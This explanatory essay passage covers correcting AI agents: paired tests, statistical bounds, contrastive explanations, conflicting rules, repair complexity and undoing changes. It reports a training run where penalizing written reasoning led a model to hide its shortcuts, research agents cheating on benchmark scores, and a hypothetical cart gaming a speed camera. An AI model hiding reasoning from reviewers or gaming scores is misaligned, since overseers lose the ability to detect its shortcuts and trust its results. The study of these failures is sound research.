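A correction can also seem to carry over when it has changed only what the reviewer sees. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it to check for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when training put pressure on that reasoning, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Over the course of training:

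- The frequency of words about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often. But it comes from one small run, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

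The cart could do something similar, even though it produces no text. Suppose the engineers detect speeding with a camera that covers only the first 3 meters of the bay, and penalize the cart whenever the camera records more than 1 m/s. Training would reward the cart for crossing those 3 meters slowly and then speeding up. The retrained cart's detour past the packing tables is another example. In both cases the penalty reduces the quantity it measures, so the engineers need a separate measurement, not used in training, to check whether the fix worked.

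### Targeted fixes that held

Some targeted fixes have carried over well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten specific failures in small open models. The failures included deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

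For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks that tested the same failure in different ways. For example, the benchmarks for harmful requests disguised them as role-play, reworded them, or added text designed to confuse the model.

Each benchmark measured what fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model had closed. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product, so they couldn't succeed by fixing only one version of a problem. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gaps averages 53% but has a geometric mean of zero.

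Chen and colleagues then tested the results in three ways:

- **A benchmark the agents had never seen.** The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.
- **Larger models.** The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.
- **Simulated conversations.** An auditing program called Petri tried to provoke the bad behavior over one, three or five turns. The corrected models did better in almost every case.

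The Petri results are the cleanest evidence, because Chen and colleagues had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to test further. When they optimized for a single benchmark, the fixes didn't generalize. Likewise, practice on two tasks helped the robot editor only on those tasks.

The evidence that fixes leave other behavior intact is weaker. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. This check could miss a small loss, and it wouldn't detect changes in other behaviors. In a separate experiment, agents worked for a week on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures at the same time. This result makes it less likely that fixing one of the ten must worsen another, but it doesn't cover behaviors outside those ten.

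The agents sometimes tried to improve the score without improving the model. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, such as building training data that imitated the benchmark or resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. Without that monitoring, some apparent fixes might have been no better than the quieter reasoning in Google's training run.

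### When fixes carried over and when they did harm

| Study | Conditions for carrying over | Conditions for failure or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, one sentence | The policy gets only a magnitude wrong, in the same way at the same moment of every run | The policy misunderstands the task or lacks a plan, or it already succeeds on most runs |
| Huang and colleagues, shared editor | The editor practices on many tasks and makes modest corrections, and the base policy rarely succeeds | The editor practices on two or four tasks, makes large corrections, or edits a competent policy |
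| Christie and colleagues, skillbook | The system merges remarks from many tasks and checks them against programs that worked | The robot retrieves remarks that don't apply |
| Betley and colleagues, insecure code | No broad change when the examples have a harmless purpose | The examples also fit a broader, harmful lesson |
| Rao and colleagues, reversal | Quick recovery when the safe answers are longer than the risky ones | Most of the quick recovery disappears when the lengths match |
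| Google, penalty on reasoning | No evidence of fewer shortcuts | The penalty applies to what the model writes about its shortcuts |
| Chen and colleagues, ten failures | The score requires progress on several different tests at once | The training method targets a single test |

Only Kwon et al. and Christie et al. used corrections that people gave in words, and neither measured harm across all the tasks the robot could already do. The best measurements of harm come from the shared editor, which learned without a reviewer, so applying them to a supervisor's remark takes some extrapolation.

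Several of these conditions favor the cart, since its error is one of magnitude and recurs on every trip through the bay. The formula for the gain also suggests limiting the fix to the bay. In the earlier hypothetical example of 100 deliveries, the base cart failed on 36 of 40 trips through the bay but only 3 of 60 elsewhere. Inside the bay, the fix could rescue up to 36 deliveries and harm at most 4. Elsewhere it could rescue at most 3 and harm up to 57, so even a fix that rarely went wrong there would probably do more harm than good.

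Keeping the fix out of the other aisles removes most of that risk, but the fix then can't help in a second loading bay that nobody has mentioned. Similarly, the simulated humanoids recovered from fewer new pushes when their recorded successes were protected. If the supervisor wants the limit to apply in every bay, the engineers will need examples from several bays and examples of yellow-painted aisles where the cart should keep its speed.

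## How can a reviewer check that nothing else broke?

The supervisor can see that the cart now slows down in the bay. Checking that it still drives well everywhere else is harder, because she has many more places to check and no particular failure to look for.

### Testing in pairs

The basic check is a paired test, which runs the agent with and without the fix from identical starts and counts the episodes the fix rescued and harmed. In the earlier hypothetical example of 100 deliveries, the fix rescued 30 deliveries in the bay and harmed 1, but elsewhere it rescued 1 and harmed 5.

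An exact *McNemar test* shows whether chance could easily explain such a split. It ignores the episodes that ended the same way both times. If the fix made no difference, each remaining episode would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least this uneven.

Outside the bay there were six such tosses, which can land in 2⁶ = 64 ways. In 1 + 6 = 7 of these, at most one delivery is rescued, and in another 7, at most one is harmed. The p-value is therefore 14/64, or 0.22, so chance could easily explain the five harmed deliveries. In the bay, the same calculation gives 64/2³¹, or about 0.00000003.

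A p-value of 0.22 isn't evidence that the fix is harmless. If the engineers ran twice as many deliveries and got the same proportions (2 rescued and 10 harmed), the p-value would drop to 0.039. The test also can't reach the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six changed outcomes, however one-sided they are. If the engineers pooled all 100 deliveries, the p-value would be 0.00004, which looks convincing but hides the possible harm outside the bay.

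### When the same policy gives different results

A policy with unchanged weights can produce different outcomes from the same start, which many engineers would not expect. Abbas and Seraj reran unchanged policies on the simulated robot arm whose misread instruction they had repaired, and about a third of the paired outcomes flipped. In one case, the unedited policy fell from 14 to 8 successes out of 16. Six runs went from success to failure and none went the other way, which gives a p-value of 0.031 by the coin-toss calculation. If they had edited the weights in between, they would probably have blamed the edit.

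The first camera images and movements differed between runs, even with the same random seed and robot position. The cause isn't certain, but graphics processors may compute the simulation slightly differently each time. The robot also carries out several movements before it looks again, which can amplify small differences.

Because of this noise, averages and counts of harmed episodes are equally easy to misread. One of their edits changed a single number to make the gripper close more readily. Over seven tasks, the policy succeeded in 117 of 240 runs both before and after the edit, but 37 runs went from failure to success and 37 from success to failure. Those 74 changes are 31% of the runs, about the same share as in a rerun with no edit, so the 37 new failures don't show that the edit broke anything.

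In a companion study, successes at stacking blocks rose from 23 to 36 of 64 when the researchers made the same adjustment outside the network. But an unchanged policy in that study also went from 26 to 35 successes when they ran it again.

Engineers can guard against such mistakes in several ways:

- **Rerun the old policy as a control.** If a second run of the old cart also turns four or five successes outside the bay into failures, the five harmed deliveries mean little.
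- **Keep some starts for the final test.** Engineers who try 20 useless fixes on the same starts have up to a 64% chance that at least one passes a 5% test. They should freeze the fix before scoring it on starts they haven't used. The same problem arises with many tasks, so when Abbas and Seraj tested editors on seven tasks, they multiplied the smallest p-value, 0.0037, by seven.
- **Alternate the order.** If the old policy always runs first, any drift in the equipment looks like an effect of the fix.
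- **Separate the editor from the examiner.** In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (2026), an agent edits a policy but can't change the simulator, the reward or the way the policy is scored. Other components choose among its edits and audit the result on held-out episodes.

More runs also help, but slowly. If 30% of pairs flip, the smallest change in success rate that n pairs can reliably detect is about 2.8 × √(0.3/n). That is 19 percentage points with 64 pairs and 10 with 256. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 940 pairs.

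Noise varies between setups, and the rerun by Huang and colleagues harmed only 2.0% of episodes. With a noisier simulator, the engineers could run each policy ten times from each start. If the old cart succeeds all ten times from a start and the new one succeeds only twice, that is much better evidence of harm than a single change from success to failure.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the engineers run 300 independent deliveries and the fix breaks none of them. If the fix broke 1% of deliveries, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can be 95% confident that the breakage rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound after n clean episodes is roughly 3/n. With three broken deliveries out of 300, the bound would rise to about 2.6%.

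A bound of 1% still allows ten broken deliveries in every 1,000. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 clean deliveries. A fix can break only deliveries that used to succeed, so the bound on the share of successes lost should be calculated from those alone. If the old cart succeeded on 200 of the 300, that bound is 1.5%.

The bound applies only to deliveries like the tested ones. If all 300 were made on one dry night, they provide little evidence about wet mornings, and repeating one delivery 300 times tests only that delivery.

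Even a fair sample of test deliveries can miss rare situations. Suppose a truck reverses toward the cart on one delivery in 2,000. A random sample of 300 deliveries has an 86% chance of including no such case, so a fix that fails every time this happens would usually pass. The engineers should stage the situation instead. If the cart handles 300 varied, staged encounters without a new failure, the bound on the rate of new failures is 1% in that situation, or about one delivery in 200,000 overall.

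Staging works only for situations that someone has thought of. A verifier can cover the rest if the engineers have a model of the cart. Like the method of Kresse and colleagues, it may raise false alarms about states the real system can't reach. Computing the exact set of reachable states is impossible in general, because for some classes of systems no algorithm can always decide whether a state is reachable.

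### Showing the reviewer what changed

A supervisor who receives only a success rate can't tell whether the cart is doing what she asked. She would recognize the detour past the packing tables immediately if someone described it to her. Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, developed a way to generate such descriptions. Their explanations list where the new policy acts differently, what it does instead, and how the results change. For the cart, one might read:

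*Starting from the depot, braking instead of holding speed 4 meters before the bay, then driving at 1 m/s instead of 3 m/s in the bay, will lead to less speeding but a later delivery.*

The method produces an explanation in four steps:

1. **Find the differences.** A state counts as *diverging* if the two policies' most likely actions differ clearly and lead to different next states. The program runs one policy until it reaches such a state, then splits the run in two and follows each policy separately. It limits the number of splits because the number of runs grows exponentially.
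2. **Group them.** A simple classifier turns the diverging states into regions with readable rules, such as "within 4 meters of the bay".
3. **Estimate the consequences.** The user chooses which outcomes matter, including ones that training ignored. The program reports each as better, worse or unknown, depending on how certain the estimate is.
4. **Combine the results.** The explanation lists the regions in the order the agent meets them, and groups starting points that lead to the same changes.

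If the policies differ in hundreds of places, the explanation will be too long to be useful. Yao and colleagues therefore also search for a new policy that needs only a short explanation. They count how often the new policy departs from the old one's usual action, and maximize the reward while keeping the expected count below a limit κ. This is the same kind of constrained problem as a limit on speeding, except that the limit is on how much the policy changes.

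Yao and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 11 states and on a simulated agent moving across a plane. On the plane, the user wanted the agent to collect rewards and stay within a strip. The highest-scoring policy needed three changes. With κ = 2, the agent collected less reward but stayed in the strip longer, which the user might prefer. A standard method for improving policies found only the highest-scoring one. They didn't test whether people understood the explanations or made better decisions with them.

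A short explanation can also describe the wrong change. If the program counts regions, slowing down for the bay takes two changes, one in the braking strip and one in the bay. The detour takes one, at the junction, so a tight budget would favor it. The supervisor would see the detour in the explanation and could reject it. But she wouldn't see a change in an action that the cart takes only occasionally, because the method compares the most likely actions and ignores small differences in probability.

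### When corrections contradict each other

A fix that breaks nothing when it is added can still conflict with a later one. Suppose the dispatcher complains that the cart now blocks the 10-meter bay, and asks for it to clear the bay within 8 seconds. Crossing takes at least 10 seconds at the 1 m/s limit, so no policy can obey both rules, even though each is reasonable on its own.

A solver can detect this before anyone retrains the cart. Let v be the cart's average speed in the bay and t the time it takes to cross. The conditions are

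v ≤ 1, t ≤ 8 and v × t = 10

The first two imply that v × t is at most 8, so no values satisfy all three.

With 50 corrections, the engineers also need to know which ones clash. They can remove one rule at a time and check the rest, leaving the rule out if the others still conflict and putting it back if they don't. The remaining rules form a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, meaning they conflict together but would be compatible if any one were removed. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes a planning tool that shows users such a subset and lets them resolve one conflict at a time. The tool can also propose a *minimal correction subset*, rules whose removal makes all the others compatible.

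Some conditions, such as the length of the bay, must never be removed. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (2026) describes a system that assigns trains to platforms. If route choices suggested by machine learning make the problem unsolvable, the system releases only choices involved in the conflict and keeps all the operational constraints.

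Other conflicts arise only in certain situations. Suppose the dispatcher wants the bay cleared within 8 seconds only when a truck starts reversing. The rules now conflict only if the cart still has more than 8 meters to go at that moment. A solver that looks for one delivery satisfying both rules will find one and miss the conflict, so it has to check every state the cart can reach. Checking each rule's safe set separately can also miss the conflict, because with 10 meters to go and 8 seconds left, the cart can keep either rule but not both.

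### Finding the smallest repair

The engineers could raise the speed limit to 1.25 m/s or extend the time limit to 10 seconds. Either repair changes one number by 25%, but the supervisor and the dispatcher would hardly consider them equivalent. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark that includes impossible requests, counts edits and notes that this gives no common scale for comparing changes to things like time and permissions. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) relaxes only the negotiable rules, by the smallest total amount. Even then, several equally small relaxations can lead to different behavior, so someone still has to choose between them.

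Computing the smallest repair can be hard even when people agree on how to measure its size. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games* (Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli, 2023) studies an agent that must reach a target whatever an opponent does. Given a strategy that fails, the task is to change the agent's choice in as few states as possible so that it always reaches the target.

The proof that finding the smallest repair is hard can be illustrated with a warehouse puzzle. At every junction, a cart can either drive straight to the dock or let an unhelpful dispatcher send it to a neighboring junction. Under the current policy, the cart always lets the dispatcher choose, so it can be sent back and forth forever. Making it drive to the dock from every junction would fix this, but with more changes than necessary. The repair works as long as no two neighboring junctions keep the old choice. Finding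 the fewest junctions to change is the Vertex Cover problem, which is *NP-complete*, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

Gaillard and colleagues compared an exact algorithm with a greedy one that always makes the change that repairs the most states. On puzzles of this type with 80 junctions, the exact algorithm took 1,385 seconds. The greedy one took 11 seconds but made about 8% more changes. On randomly generated games, the two gave almost identical results. Repair also preserved much more of the old strategy than solving the game from scratch. When the targets shifted slightly in games with 200 states, repair changed about 11 choices on average, compared with 37 for a new solution. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, by Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues, speeds up the search by merging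 states that are equivalent for the repair.

The difficulty also arises outside games. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that it is also NP-complete to find the smallest change to an accepted rule that makes the rule separate good runs from bad ones. *Global Coherence* (2026) shows that detecting an inconsistency can take little computation even when finding the smallest repair is hard. Engineers can therefore check for conflicts after every correction, even if they sometimes have to settle for a repair that isn't the smallest. The repair that changes the fewest choices may not be the least disruptive anyway, because a change at a busy junction counts the same as a change at one the cart never visits.

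### Priorities, expiry and retraction

Lawyers have long had rules for resolving conflicts between laws, and Vasconcelos, Norman and Kollingbaum (2009) formalized two of them for software agents. Under *lex superior*, the rule from the higher authority takes precedence, so the cart keeps to 1 m/s if the supervisor outranks the dispatcher. Under *lex posterior*, the newer rule takes precedence, so the cart speeds up to 1.25 m/s.

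Letting the newest rule win is convenient for preferences, since people change their minds, but it is dangerous for safety limits, because a casual remark about delays could cancel a limit without anyone noticing. The engineers could mark the speed limit as non-negotiable, or let the dispatcher's rule override it only while a truck is reversing. That exception would leave the limit in force on almost every delivery.

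Conflicts build up because people keep adding exceptions and revising what they want, as *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) points out. Some corrections should therefore expire. If the supervisor asked for 1 m/s because workers were repairing the floor, the rule can have an end date or stop applying when they finish. A permanent safety limit shouldn't expire. It's safer to require an explicit retraction, as TellOnce does before it drops a user's old requirement.

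### Undoing a correction

A correction is easiest to retract if it is still a separate piece. Engineers can delete a rule from a shield and recompute the safe set, or remove a patch. If they retrained the policy, they have no separate piece to delete, and restoring the old weights also removes every later correction. They can subtract a weight edit, but they may have computed later edits for a model that already contained it.

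*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes that language-model agents make to their own settings, tools and files can be undone. A model proposed one change for each of 600 tasks, along with a procedure for undoing it. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 failed the undo check. For example, a procedure that undoes a change to a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds must have recorded the original 30. If the change created the setting, the procedure must delete it. Given a wider range of undo operations and up to four attempts, the model produced a working procedure for 180 of the 197.

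They also tested whether an agent could undo one change after making a second, legitimate one:

| Method | Second change elsewhere | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything from a saved copy | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Procedure written by the model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring everything always failed because it also erased the second change. The simple method of saving only the affected values did best, and the model's procedure never succeeded where that method failed. Both of these methods did much worse when the changes overlapped, so two corrections to the cart's speed in the same bay would be harder to separate than one for the bay and one for the corridors.

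An undo procedure also needs testing in varied situations. When Sah and colleagues checked procedures in only two situations, 16.8% of those that passed were unreliable. With 20 situations they found no false passes, although that doesn't prove the risk is zero. The stricter check also rejected some procedures that were reliable enough, and the share of tasks with an accepted undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

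EvoUndo restores only the parts of the agent's own software that it models. It doesn't cover outside services or irreversible effects, so if the supervisor retracts the log agent's permission to delete files, she still won't get the deleted speed logs back.
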